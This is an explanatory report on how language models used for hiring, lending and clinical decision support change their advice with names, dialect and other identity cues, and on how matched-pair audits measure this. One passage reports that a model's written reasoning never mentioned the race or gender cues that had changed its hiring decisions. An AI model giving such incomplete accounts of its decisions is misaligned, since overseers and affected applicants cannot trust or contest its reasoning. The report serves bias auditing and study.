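# Language models as decision support in hiring, lending and healthcare, and how their advice changes with a person's identity

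## Language models as advisers on decisions about people

A large language model is a computer program that responds to text with text. Employers now use these models to sort job applications, lenders use them to assess requests for credit, and clinicians use them to summarise records and suggest diagnoses or treatments. These are all forms of decision support, in which a person or organisation uses a model's summary, score, ranking or recommendation to help make a decision about someone.

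The model's input usually reveals something about the person being assessed. A CV includes a name, a loan file an address, and a medical record an age and a sex. Many countries forbid discrimination based on certain traits, such as race, sex, age or disability, which are usually called protected characteristics. An identity cue is anything in the input that states or implies one of them. A proxy is a cue that correlates with a protected characteristic without naming it, as a college, a postcode or a gap in employment can. If a model's advice changes with such cues while the relevant facts stay the same, two equally qualified people can get different answers, and the person relying on the advice may not know.

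### From prompt to answer

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word across a very large body of text. Many then train it further with reinforcement learning, which steers the model towards responses that people prefer. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), a study from ChatGPT's developer OpenAI, describes both stages. The trained model receives a prompt, which contains the user's instructions and any documents. It calculates a probability for each possible next word, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The selection usually involves some chance, so the same prompt can produce different answers.

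In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave fourteen models a very short hiring prompt. They told each model to act as a hiring manager, supplied a job posting and a candidate's profile, and asked for a one-word answer, "yes" or "no", on whether to call the candidate for a phone screen. They did not specify which factors should count or how much.

Older scoring software works from a fixed list of attributes. The US Code of Federal Regulations (2014) defines a credit scoring system as one that judges creditworthiness "mechanically, based on key attributes of the applicant" and aspects of the transaction. A designer might choose income, existing debts and repayment history, assign points to each and add them up. The applicant's name cannot affect the total unless someone made it a field, though other fields, such as postcode, can still act as proxies for identity. In a language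 model's prompt, the name is part of the same text as the qualifications, and any word in that text can alter the probabilities of the words that follow, even if nobody intends it to.

### Who makes the final choice

The forms of decision support differ in how much of the choice they leave to a person.

| Form | What the model supplies | Who settles the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | A shortened CV, loan file or medical record | A person, working from the facts that the summary kept |
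| Score | A number or grade for each case | A person, if they look behind the grade |
| Ranking | The cases in order | A person, probably starting at the top |
| Recommendation | A proposed action, such as "interview", "decline" or "order a scan" | A person, who accepts or overrides it |
| Automatic rejection | A score that falls below a set threshold | The threshold, before any person sees the case |

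In practice, these categories overlap. For *Recruitment rewired* (2026), the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, spoke to more than 30 employers. Their tools ranged from CV scoring to psychometric games. Some may not have been language models, but the question of who decides is the same for all of them. The ICO's test is whether a human can really influence the decision before it takes effect, and has the authority, discretion and competence to change it.

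*Meaningful human involvement*, the chapter on human oversight in the ICO's report, describes a tool that grades job candidates red, amber or green. The hiring manager is trained to review every score but concentrates on the greens, looks at some of the ambers and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treats those red rejections as solely automated, even though the manager clicked the button. In a second example, which counts as a human decision, a recruiter goes through every candidate's score, profile and answers, and can also consult the CVs, before deciding. The classification depends entirely on what the reviewer does, so it can differ within one hiring round if a successful candidate gets real human consideration and an unsuccessful one gets none.

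Some employers also reject applicants automatically. The ICO's *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026) warns applicants that a score below a threshold may end their application before a recruiter can review it. Rejection by score differs from the "kill questions" in the ICO's *Key findings*, such as whether the applicant has the right to work in the UK. Those questions apply a fixed yes-or-no rule without evaluating the candidate, and the ICO does not class the result as a decision.

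Most of the employers believed they were using their tools only to support decisions. The ICO's *Introduction* to the report says that it contacted 37 of them and concluded that 16 were probably automating decisions. The ICO had picked employers that seemed likely to use such tools, so the figure can't be generalised to all employers. But it suggests that an organisation's own description of its process is weak evidence of whether a person or a tool is making the decisions.

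Model developers also set limits. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit automating high-stakes actions without human review in areas that include employment, credit and medicine. How much this protects people depends on what counts as review, since the manager who glances at red scores could arguably claim to have done some.

### The same CV under two names

In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) gave language models a human-resources administrator's CV under two names, Mrs. Emily Walker and Mr. Ryan Allen, with identical work history, education and skills. They did the same with 2,483 other CVs. One of the models, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, estimated salaries that were $899 higher on average for the male versions. Its lists of the five most suitable jobs overlapped only partly between versions, though some of the difference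 may be ordinary variation between runs. Its written recommendations used more words suggesting warmth for the women and more suggesting initiative and competence for the men.

An identity-sensitive output is an answer, like this one, that changes when only the identity cues in the input change. The wording around a name can matter as much as the name, and the two versions here also differed in title, pronouns and a few descriptive phrases. Walker was "understanding" and a "people manager", while Allen was "technical" and a "technical lead". When Keita and colleagues gave both versions of 300 CVs the same descriptions, the male name, title and pronouns still raised the salary estimate in three of four models playing an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four playing a senior expert.

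In most hiring and lending, the people being judged, such as Emily Walker and Ryan Allen, never write to the model themselves. The person asking has an identity too. Eloundou and colleagues call fairness to the user "first-person" fairness and fairness to the people a system ranks or assesses "third-person" fairness. One exchange can involve both, as in their example of a user named Lakisha who asks a chatbot for help with a reference letter for Emily. Someone who asks a chatbot about their own chest pain is both the user and the person the answer concerns.

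Some chatbots store the user's name, so Eloundou and colleagues tested for first-person effects by re-running real requests under different names. For one request about "ECE", ChatGPT sometimes suggested educational projects and sometimes engineering ones, and the mix shifted with the user's name. Changing "5" to "some" in the request made the difference disappear, so a single pair of answers proves very little. Across random English requests, fewer than 0.1% of the pairs of answers showed harmful gender stereotypes, and the researchers found no significant difference in quality between the sexes. These results are reassuring about everyday chat but are much weaker evidence about screening, because people mostly ask chatbots for things like help with their own CVs, not to judge someone else's.

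### When identity may matter

A model's advice should sometimes change with a person's identity. In healthcare, age and pregnancy affect which conditions are likely and which drugs are safe, so a model that ignored them would give worse advice. In lending, a name on a loan file identifies the borrower but has no bearing on whether the borrower will repay. *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications*, from the CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, bars lenders from considering race or sex in any aspect of a credit transaction unless the law specifically provides otherwise.

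Lenders may consider age in some ways but not others. Under the same US rule, a statistically sound scoring system may use age as long as it doesn't deduct points from applicants aged 62 or over for being old. A loan officer relying on judgement may not refuse someone for being 60, but may ask whether that person's income after retirement will cover the remaining payments.

Much of the research on fairness has overlooked this distinction. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 37 sets of questions that test language models for bias and found that 32 treated any difference between groups as a fault. They argue for measuring both whether a model distinguishes between groups when it should and whether it does so only then. One of their questions concerns a clothing shop that bans headwear. The shop can refuse to let an applicant wear a baseball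 cap, but US law requires it to make reasonable accommodation for religious practice, so the answer is different for a hijab.

That question has a factual answer in law. Others depend on values, and Wang and colleagues separate the two kinds. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) gives two examples of the second kind, which are whether there should be efforts to raise the representation of particular groups among university teachers and among sewing machine operators. The paper holds that people should be treated equally unless there is a factual disparity or a history of underrepresentation to address. People who reject affirmative action would dispute that exception, and testing a model cannot settle the disagreement. A name on a CV or a loan file is a much simpler case, and changing the output because of identity would require a very strong justification. In medicine, one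 first has to ask whether a competent clinician would also have changed the answer.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Discrimination law, particularly in the United States, distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected characteristic. Disparate impact means that a neutral-looking practice harms one group more than another without adequate justification.

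*Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2022) gives examples of disparate treatment and disparate impact from lawsuits that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission brought. In the first, staff at two branches of a chain of adult shops told a male applicant that the company did not consider men for sales jobs, which would be disparate treatment if true. In the second, a trucking company gave every applicant the same physical abilities test, and the commission alleged that the test had a disparate impact on women.

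A language model's advice can involve disparate treatment or disparate impact. Marking the same CV down when it carries a Black-sounding name would be disparate treatment. Marking down every CV with an employment gap could be disparate impact, since it may fall hardest on women who left work to raise children, and the employer would then have to show that the gap matters for the job. Comparing one CV under two names can reveal disparate treatment but not disparate impact, because the gap appears in both copies. Not every sector's law recognises both. As of August 2026, the CFPB's rule no longer treats disparate impact by itself as a violation of the US credit discrimination statute.

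### How human recruiters compare

People also respond to names, so it makes sense to compare a model with a human doing the same job. Researchers can measure the human response in hiring by sending employers fictitious applications and counting the replies.

In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with 4,870 CVs. They randomly gave each CV a distinctively White or Black name. Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with White names and 6.45% of those with Black names. The gap, meaning the difference between two groups' rates of a favourable answer, was 3.2 percentage points. An extra year of experience raised the callback rate by about 0.4 points, so a White name helped an applicant about as much as eight more years of experience. A stronger CV raised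 the callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for White names, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black names, a rise small enough to be chance.

The experiment has limits that its authors acknowledge. It counted callbacks, not job offers or wages, and covered only jobs advertised in newspapers. It also relied on distinctively Black names, which many Black Americans do not have.

Kline and colleagues repeated the exercise on a far larger scale, starting in 2019, with 83,643 applications to entry-level jobs at 108 of the largest US companies. Employers contacted 25.1% of applicants with White names and 23.0% of those with Black names, a gap of 2.1 percentage points. The gap varied a great deal by company, and the fifth of companies with the largest gaps accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Men and women did equally well on average, but only because some companies favoured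 men and others favoured women. An average gap of zero can hide a good deal of discrimination by individual firms, and the same applies to language models. Some of these companies may have had screening software, but the gaps varied little between the vendors behind their hiring websites, so software is an unlikely source of the differences between firms.

Gao and colleagues modelled their test of language models on these experiments. The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, favoured White names by 2.12 points, almost exactly the human figure. Models from 2024 onwards showed either no clear gap or a gap of up to 3 points in favour of Black names. In this one task, then, the human and model effects are similar in size but don't always favour the same group. They may differ more in how widely they spread, because an applicant rejected by one biased company can try a fairer one, but if many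 companies adopt the same model, the applicant could face the same bias at all of them.

These experiments cover hiring alone, and their figures cannot stand in for how loan officers or doctors behave.

### Five questions for comparing the sectors

A two-point gap means different things in a job application, a mortgage and an emergency department. Five questions make it possible to compare the three settings.

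1. How many decisions do the models touch? The ICO describes a company with about 10,000 applicants for 100 posts. If those applicants came equally from two groups, a two-point gap at the first screen would stop 100 more people from one group than from the other.
2. How large is the gap, and which group does it favour? The useful yardsticks are what humans do with the same cases and how much the model's answers vary when nobody changes the identity cues at all.
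3. How severe is the harm, and can anyone reverse it? A rejected applicant can usually apply elsewhere. A borrower may get credit later but lose the house in the meantime, and a missed diagnosis can be permanent.
4. How likely is anyone to notice? People see their own result and never the one they would have had under another name. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment 83% of the advertisements produced no callback for any of the fictitious applicants, so silence from an employer told an applicant almost nothing.
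5. How can the person get the decision corrected? They need to know that a model played a part, and they need to reach someone with the power to change the result. The ICO found that many employers had a standard procedure for contesting a decision, but that candidates often received only general information about the tools.

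## How signs of identity reach and change a model's answer

A person's identity can affect a language model's advice only through something in the model's input. These identity cues come in six main types. Most also convey information other than a protected characteristic, which makes their effects harder to interpret.

| Type of cue | Example | What else it may convey |
|---|---|---|
| Stated attribute | "I am a younger male immigrant professional" | That the writer thinks it relevant |
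| Name | Emily, Lakisha | Education, income, citizenship |
| Honorific or pronouns | "Mrs.", "he/him" | Marital status |
| Proxy | Membership of a college's alumni network | Prestige, region |
| Dialect or writing style | "Imma stay in my room" | Informality, region |
| Stored information | A chatbot's saved note of the user's name | Whatever else the user said earlier |

Real documents combine these cues. Keita and colleagues gave each version of a CV a name, an honorific, pronouns and a clause listing affiliations and, for some groups, languages. They checked whether models could tell which group each version was meant to signal. Four models identified the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions at least 98.5% of the time. They identified the Native American versions only 48% of the time and the White versions only 8%, mostly because they answered that they could not tell. If a model responds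 differently to the Black and White versions, part of the reason may be that only the Black version clearly signals a group.

Replacing the honorific "Ms." with "Mrs." changed the salary gap between male and female versions by $570 when GPT-3.5 played an ordinary recruiter, but had no clear effect in the other four models.

Chatbots can also carry cues over from earlier conversations. ChatGPT's memory feature saves facts about users, most often their name. When Eloundou and colleagues wrote in 2024, ChatGPT had access to a name in about 15% of a user's chats. Users can also write a profile of themselves. Harmful gender stereotypes were about twice as common when GPT-4o-mini got the name from memory as when it got it from a profile. The instructions that came with the profile stated that the profile was irrelevant to 99% of requests. This might explain the difference, but that is a guess.

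### How a model infers a group

A model converts its input into long lists of numbers, called activations, and recalculates them in a series of steps, called layers, before it produces an answer. Each list is like a set of map coordinates, but with thousands of dimensions instead of two. Texts with related meanings tend to have coordinates close together.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found directions for race and gender in a model's activations. For race, they ran two sets of short texts through the model, one about White people and one about Black people, and averaged the activations for each set. Subtracting one average from the other gave them a direction. The position of a new text along that direction indicates which group's texts it resembles more. The direction is a by-product of the model's training.

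A direction that researchers can find in a model may not affect its answers, so Karvonen and Marks also tested whether the race direction does. They took CVs without names and added one line saying that the candidate belonged to a college's alumni technology network. The colleges were Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, and Georgetown and Emory, which are mostly White and in the same two cities. The models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges, but the difference shrank sharply when the researchers moved the activations to the midpoint of the race direction.

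Karvonen and Marks had calculated the direction from texts unrelated to these colleges, so the result suggests that a college and an explicit sign of race affect the answer partly through the same internal feature. It isn't conclusive, because a college also signals prestige and region, as they acknowledge, and the direction could have picked up some of that. The test also needs access to a model's activations, so it covered only open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. It is reasonable to infer that closed commercial models work the same way.

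The models' written explanations did not reveal that demographic cues had affected their decisions. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 CVs on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its hiring decision when only those cues changed, and its reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

### How names divide into tokens

Before a model processes text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are chunks from a fixed vocabulary. A common word is usually one token, and a rarer one is usually split into several. For example, "Emily" may be a single token while "Emilee" is split into "Emi" and "lee", although an employer would see almost no difference between the names.

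Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, ran nearly half a million first names from Florida's voter register through the tokenizers of 12 models. Only 4,052 names were single tokens in all 12. Among 7,469 fairly common names, 47.2% of those typical of White people were a single token in at least one tokenizer, compared with 17.6% of those typical of Black people. The share was highest for White men's names (64.8%) and lowest for Black women's names (12.1%). Popularity and length explain part of this, since short, frequent strings are more likely to be single tokens. But after adjusting for both, the odds that a Black name was a single token were still 0.42 times those for a White name.

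Nayeem and Rafiei then tested whether models assess people differently when their names have more tokens. They paired single-token names with names of two or three tokens, matching each pair on race, gender, popularity and length, and put them into prompts about fellowships, hiring, lending and clinical assessment. Partway through the model's calculation, they measured the probability of various adjectives as the next word. Each adjective had a weight, which in the fellowship prompts was 5 for "excellent", 0.94 for "promising" and minus 3.13 for "lacking". They multiplied each probability by its weight and added up the results to get a score for the name. Moving one percentage point of probability from "lacking" to "excellent" raises this score by about 0.08.

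The single-token names scored higher on average in all of the settings. In the clinical prompts, a higher score meant more concern about the person's health. The averages for the other three hide large differences between models:

| Model | Fellowship | Hiring | Lending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.366 | 0.200 | 0.154 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.026 | 0.013 | 0.002 |
| Ministral-3B | 0.001 | 0.004 | −0.003 |
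| Average | 0.131 | 0.072 | 0.051 |

Almost all of the average effect comes from Qwen. In a wider test of eight models, 23 of 32 combinations of model and setting favoured the single-token names on these scores, and some clearly went the other way. The scores also come from an intermediate stage of the calculation, so they don't measure differences in the advice a user would receive. By the end of the calculation, the fellowship difference had weakened and the hiring difference had reversed, while the lending difference remained positive.

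Nayeem and Rafiei do not present the number of tokens in a name as the cause of the adjectives a model gives it. They could not observe how often each name appeared in the training text, or in what contexts. A name that appears often in flattering contexts might get both its own token and better adjectives.

The experiment compared names only within the same group, so it does not show whether tokenizers put Black candidates at a disadvantage, even though fewer Black names are single tokens. Recent models also did not favour White names in the hiring test by Gao and colleagues, so if the number of tokens had any effect there, something else outweighed it. The number of tokens does complicate name-swapping tests, because replacing Emily with a less common name may change it as well as the apparent race.

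### Why the favoured group can change

Models first learn from text that contains the patterns of the society that produced it. Early language systems completed "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker". Later training, such as reinforcement learning, can weaken these patterns.

Eloundou and colleagues tested whether later training reduces stereotypes by comparing four OpenAI models before and after reinforcement learning. One user's entire prompt was "What is 44:4". Before reinforcement learning, GPT-4o-mini's answer was about a ratio of adults to infants when the user was named Melissa, and about chromosomes when the user was named Anthony. Afterwards, the answer for both names was that 44 divided by 4 is 11. Across tasks the researchers had chosen because bias had appeared on them, harmful gender stereotypes were roughly 3 to 12 times less common in the finished models.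 Other safety measures may have contributed, but the comparison is direct evidence that later training can reduce a stereotype.

Later training may also reverse a bias learned from text, though this is less certain. Developers train models to avoid discriminating against groups that have historically faced discrimination, and if this training outweighs the pattern in the text, the model may favour those groups instead. Some findings fit this explanation. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured White names in the hiring test by Gao and colleagues, but later models did not. Karvonen and Marks found that when prompts included realistic details about the employer, any gaps favoured Black and female candidates.

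One of their prompts quoted Meta's description of its own culture, which praises diversity, so the models might have been following the employer's stated wishes. When they removed the diversity phrases, the results changed little. This makes that explanation less likely, but it doesn't establish that later training caused the reversal, since newer models also differ from older ones in their training text and size. A better test would put the same hiring questions to one model before and after its later training.

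Nayeem and Rafiei made a similar comparison, measuring the effect of the number of tokens in a name before and after later training. In Qwen's clinical prompts, the difference between single-token and longer names was 1.539 before later training and −0.056 after it, while Llama's results barely changed. Later training can evidently change an effect tied to names even when the tokenizer stays the same, but it is still an inference that it does so for race in hiring.

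The account must also cover why women can do better than men in interview decisions but worse in salary estimates. All five models that Keita and colleagues tested gave higher salaries to the male versions of CVs. One possible reason for the difference is that developers are likely to train models against rejecting a candidate because of sex, which is a textbook case of discrimination. A single salary figure doesn't look discriminatory, and the training text reflects a world in which men earn more. This explanation is also untested.

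### When the asker's identity changes the advice

The same cues can affect people who ask for advice about their own lives. Eloundou and colleagues replayed real chats under different names and had a second model, GPT-4o, compare the two answers without being told which name had received which. GPT-4o judged whether giving one answer to a woman and the other to a man would reinforce a harmful stereotype. Chance differences can look like stereotypes, so the researchers subtracted the rate at which answers went against the stereotype from the rate at which they followed it.

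The resulting rate was very low overall but varied by task. Requests to write a story produced the most stereotypes, at more than 2% for GPT-3.5-turbo, while every other model stayed below 1% on all tasks. GPT-4o's judgements of gender stereotypes closely matched those of human raters, with a correlation of 0.86. For stereotypes about Hispanic users the correlation was only 0.34, so the results on race are less reliable. OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* also acknowledges that not everyone gives their name and that other information probably affects the answers.

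Differences can be too subtle to count as stereotypes. In *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction*, Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4 and Llama-3.1-70B for career advice with 30 prompts. They sent each prompt as eight different users, who were younger or older, male or female, and US-born or immigrants. Neither model refused anyone. GPT-4 hedged more with younger men, using more words such as "might" and "could", and Llama's tone varied more between groups. The researchers collected one answer per prompt and identity and measured tone by counting words, so the study can't show whether any user got worse advice. Both models are now old.

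Identity has a clearer effect on advice about pay. *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025) tested five models by telling them who the user was and asking what salary that person should request for a job in Denver, with each question repeated 30 times to allow for random variation. According to Keita and colleagues' review of earlier work, bias was most pronounced in this task and negligible when the study had models answer standard test questions.

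Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026), in *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, examined pay negotiations on a much larger scale. In their first study, 6,000 queries stated the candidate's gender, and men received salary targets that were on average $2,408 higher than women's. In the second, only names and pronouns indicated gender, and each of four models received 20,000 queries. All four recommended higher targets for men, but the difference was $15,915 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, about ten times the $1,594 with Llama 3.3 70B, so an average across models would mean little.

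The advice also differed on what to negotiate about. In the first study, 80% of mentions of childcare support were in advice to women, and 89% of mentions of client engagement were in advice to men. In the second, the models ranked remote work and parental leave higher for women, and stock options and relocation help higher for men. These differences closely matched the views of 500 US adults about which terms suit a traditional caregiver and which suit a traditional breadwinner. The prompts contained nothing about children or preferences, so the models apparently relied on assumptions about men and women.

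These findings are compatible with the low rate of stereotypes that OpenAI reported. Few chats are about salary negotiation, and GPT-4o was told to ignore minor differences between two answers. A salary target a few thousand dollars lower might not stand out in a single pair of answers, but such differences could add up across many users. The effect on actual pay is unknown because Born and colleagues did not test whether people follow the advice, and their second study used only names typical of White people.

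### Dialect and writing style

Changing a name in a prompt does not change the writing style, which can also suggest a person's group. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) summarises a study by Hofmann and colleagues (2024) of African American English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak. Models described African Americans in fairly positive terms when a prompt named race outright, but the same models made negative judgements when only the dialect implied race. This contrast was especially strong in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old and had been trained with human feedback. That training had apparently reduced the bias when race was named but not when dialect implied it.

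More recent open-weight models still handle the dialect differently from standard English. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six. After the line "But I ain't doing no dishes", five gave a higher probability to "I'm going to stay in my room" than to "Imma stay in my room", although the second fits the speaker better. The models also classified the sentiment of the dialect and standard English versions of the same text differently in 15% to 53% of cases. Grammar triggered the effect more strongly than other features of the dialect.

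Training is a plausible explanation. Haq and Saldías cite research that found African American English in only 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major training datasets, partly because automated filters for quality and toxicity remove it. They also cite evidence that reward models, the programs that score answers during reinforcement learning, often give lower scores to text in the dialect, so this later stage of training may reinforce the existing pattern.

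Haq and Saldías asked two open-weight models to complete sentences from Wikipedia on race, gender, religion and politics, and collected more than 24,000 answers. Some prompts stated that the user was Black, White or Singaporean, while others gave the instruction in African American or Singaporean English. Users who said they were Black got more refusals, and their answers were less similar to the original Wikipedia text. With the dialects, refusals fell almost to zero and the answers were slightly closer to the original, but they were also more negative, particularly about politics and religion. Haq and Saldías suspect that safety training makes models react to explicit words for identity but not to implied identity.

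Each dialect appeared in a single fixed instruction, which the researchers drafted with a language model's help, so the results may partly reflect that wording. Neither of the two recent studies asked a model to decide about a job, a loan or a treatment. Dialect probably matters least in CVs, which people tend to write in standard English, and most where they write freely, such as in a borrower's chat with a lender or a patient's message to a clinic.

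## How the effect of identity is measured

Comparing real applicants' results rarely shows whether identity changed a model's advice. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rate 801 real applicants for teaching jobs in a Texas school district on a scale from 1 to 5. Black and Hispanic applicants passed more often than White applicants when only a 5 counted as a pass, but less often when a 4 was enough. The estimates were imprecise, and even precise ones could not have shown whether the model was responding to race or to real differences in qualifications.

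A matched-pair audit removes the second possibility. It gives a model two cases that are identical except for identity cues and compares the answers.

### The steps of an audit

1. **Build the case.** Gao and colleagues started from 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs. For each one they generated four candidates, with schools and former employers that suited the area and industry. Gaebler and colleagues used the real teaching applications, which included CVs and transcripts of video interviews.
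2. **Swap the cues.** Gao and colleagues changed only the first and last name. Gaebler and colleagues changed names, titles and pronouns to make eight versions of each application, one for every combination of four races and two sexes. They also removed details that might contradict the new identity, such as a mention of a husband. Then they asked the models to state each applicant's race and sex, and in most cases more than 90% of the answers matched the intended group.
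3. **Fix the prompt.** Both versions get the same instructions and settings. Gao and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of words, to zero.
4. **Collect the answers.** Each version goes to the model in a separate conversation, so the model never sees the two side by side. Gao and colleagues dropped any reply that contained neither "yes" nor "no". An auditor who does this should check that the dropped replies don't come mostly from one group, because a refusal can itself be an effect of identity.
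5. **Compare within pairs.** The auditor looks at whether the two versions of each case got the same answer and, if not, which one did better.

### The gap and McNemar's test

Suppose an audit has n pairs. In b of them only the White-named candidate gets a yes, and in c of them only the Black-named candidate does. The gap in percentage points is then:

gap = 100 × (b − c) / n

A difference between the two groups' totals of yes answers can only come from pairs in which one candidate gets a yes and the other gets a no. A pair in which both get a yes adds one to each total, and a pair in which both get a no adds nothing to either.

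Gao and colleagues got these results from GPT-3.5-turbo:

| Model's answers | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Same answer for both candidates | 22,628 |
| Yes for the White-named candidate only | 953 |
| Yes for the Black-named candidate only | 443 |
| Total | 24,024 |

The difference between 953 and 443 is 510, and 510 out of 24,024 is a gap of 2.12 points in favour of White names.

McNemar's test estimates whether chance could have produced that difference. If the model had no tendency to favour either group, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and the 1,396 disagreements would split into about 698 each way. The test measures how far the actual split is from even:

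χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = 509² / 1,396 ≈ 186

Subtracting 1 makes the test slightly more conservative. Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 about one time in 20 and a value above 10.83 about one time in 1,000, so it would almost never produce 186.

The test statistic doesn't measure the size of the gap. Adding 100,000 pairs in which both candidates got a yes would leave the statistic at 186 but shrink the gap to about 0.4 points. A model can also give the two candidates different answers in many pairs without favouring either group overall. GPT-oss-120b did so in 2,803 pairs, twice as many as GPT-3.5-turbo, but 1,421 of those favoured the Black name and 1,382 the other name. The resulting gap of 0.16 points in favour of Black names is easily explained by chance.

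A result can look more certain than it is for two reasons. First, the four pairs built on one job advertisement are not independent, since a model may treat them all alike. Gao and colleagues therefore also calculated the uncertainty by resampling whole advertisements, which gave a range of 1.82 to 2.43 points for GPT-3.5-turbo. Second, testing many models makes a false alarm more likely. If 14 unbiased models each have a one-in-20 chance of a false alarm, and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is about 51%. Under a stricter threshold that corrects for this, two of the models that had appeared to favour Black names no longer showed a clear gap.

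### The noise floor

A clear gap shows that names changed some decisions. It doesn't show that names explain most of the disagreements, because a model may also change its answer when it gets the same case again or a reworded version. The amount of this variation is called the noise floor.

Gao and colleagues did not measure it. They relied on a temperature of zero to make the answers repeatable, but this works only approximately. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) resubmitted identical texts to GPT-4o-mini at that setting about two days later, and 97.2% of the decisions matched. Even if the answers were perfectly repeatable, replacing one White name with another might also have changed some of them.

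Priest's study measures the noise floor much more fully, though for complaints about financial companies rather than job applications. Two language models each rewrote 1,000 real complaints from a US public database, once for each of 36 personas, with instructions to keep every fact. The personas combined age, education, social class and type of place. Three systems then chose between no action, a non-monetary remedy and a payment.

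One of the systems, Jev, gives a probability for each remedy instead of a single answer, so Priest could measure small changes in its advice. The measure runs from 0, for identical probabilities, to 1, for no overlap. Moving five percentage points of probability from "no action" to "payment" counts as 0.05.

| What changed between the two submissions | Average movement in Jev's probabilities |
|---|---|
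| Nothing | 0.021 |
| The order of the three options | 0.058 |
| The wording, with the same persona | 0.091 |
| The wording and the persona | 0.092 |

The last kind of pair differed by 0.092, but two rewrites in the same persona differed by almost as much. An auditor who compared only the last kind might wrongly attribute the whole difference to the persona.

Priest also broke down the variation in the probability of a payment across all the versions of a complaint. Persona effects that appeared in both models' rewrites accounted for an estimated 1.6%. The choice of rewriting model accounted for 47%, and the order of the options and random noise together accounted for 12%. Another 39% came from differences specific to a single rewrite. Most of that 39% is probably due to wording, but it could include persona effects that appeared in only one model's rewrites, so 1.6% may be too low.

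For Jev, the evidence doesn't support the claim that identity drives the variation, though identity did have an effect. Complaints in older, college-educated and higher-class styles got slightly more generous remedies, but the gaps in payment rates were all under half a percentage point. Two versions of the same complaint got different payment decisions between 2.6% and 6.3% of the time, depending on the system, so a system can treat people arbitrarily even with almost no gap between groups. Rewording moves decisions in both directions and largely averages out, while a persona effect can push decisions the same way across thousands of cases.

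A small gap could also mean that a system barely responds to the facts of a complaint. To rule this out, Priest changed the facts of 200 complaints, for example by adding a documented bank error that had cost the customer money. The three systems responded to these changes 49 to 387 times as strongly as they did to the most influential persona difference.

The study's personas may resemble stereotypes more than real writers because language models wrote them, and their traits did not include race or sex. Some rewrites also altered facts. One checking model flagged a change that could affect the remedy in 3.3% of the rewrites, and another flagged one in 11.7%. Disagreement over payments was nearly as high without the flagged rewrites. The study doesn't provide a noise floor for hiring or medicine, so an auditor would have to measure it separately in those fields.

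### The adverse impact ratio

Regulators and employers often compare groups using the adverse impact ratio, which is the pass rate of the less successful group divided by that of the more successful group. If 60% of men and 45% of women pass a screen, the ratio is 45/60, or 0.75. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from 1978 US employment guidelines, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign of disparate impact.

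The ratio can give a very different impression from the gap, because it depends on how many people pass:

| Test | Gap and favoured group | Adverse impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Human employers in Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment | 3.2 points, White names | 0.67 |
| GPT-4o-mini deciding on payments in Priest's study | 0.47 points, college-educated style | 0.95 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo in the hiring test | 2.12 points, White names | about 0.98 |

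GPT-3.5-turbo has a much larger gap in pass rates than GPT-4o-mini but a better ratio, because it passed about 91% of candidates. Its pass rates were roughly 92% for White names and 90% for Black names, a ratio of almost 1. But its rejection rates were about 8% and 10%, so it rejected Black-named candidates roughly a quarter more often. If the same gap occurred in a screen that passed only 10% of candidates, the ratio would be about 0.81, close to the warning line.

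A ratio above 0.8 therefore doesn't prove that a tool is fair, and Priest notes that the guidelines allow smaller differences to count as adverse impact. Nor is a low ratio proof of discrimination. When the ratio is calculated from real applicants, it reflects differences in the applicant pool as well as the tool's behaviour, and it can be very imprecise if the pool is small. *The Complexities of Auditing Large Language Models*, the Wharton business school's summary of the teaching study, gives this imprecision as a reason for using matched pairs. Unlike a name swap, though, the ratio can detect disparate impact.

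The rule's legal standing in the United States is changing. According to the National Law Review, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) expected to take final action in November 2026 on rescinding the interpretive parts of the guidelines. TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule* reports that the commission voted 2–1 for rescission on 8 December and that liability for disparate impact remains in place. New York City's separate law on bias audits uses a similar ratio.

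### Equal treatment and valid rankings

Besides treating groups equally, a screening tool has to be valid, meaning that it picks the better candidate for reasons that matter to the job. Tossing a coin for each candidate would produce no gap between groups, but it would not be a valid way to hire.

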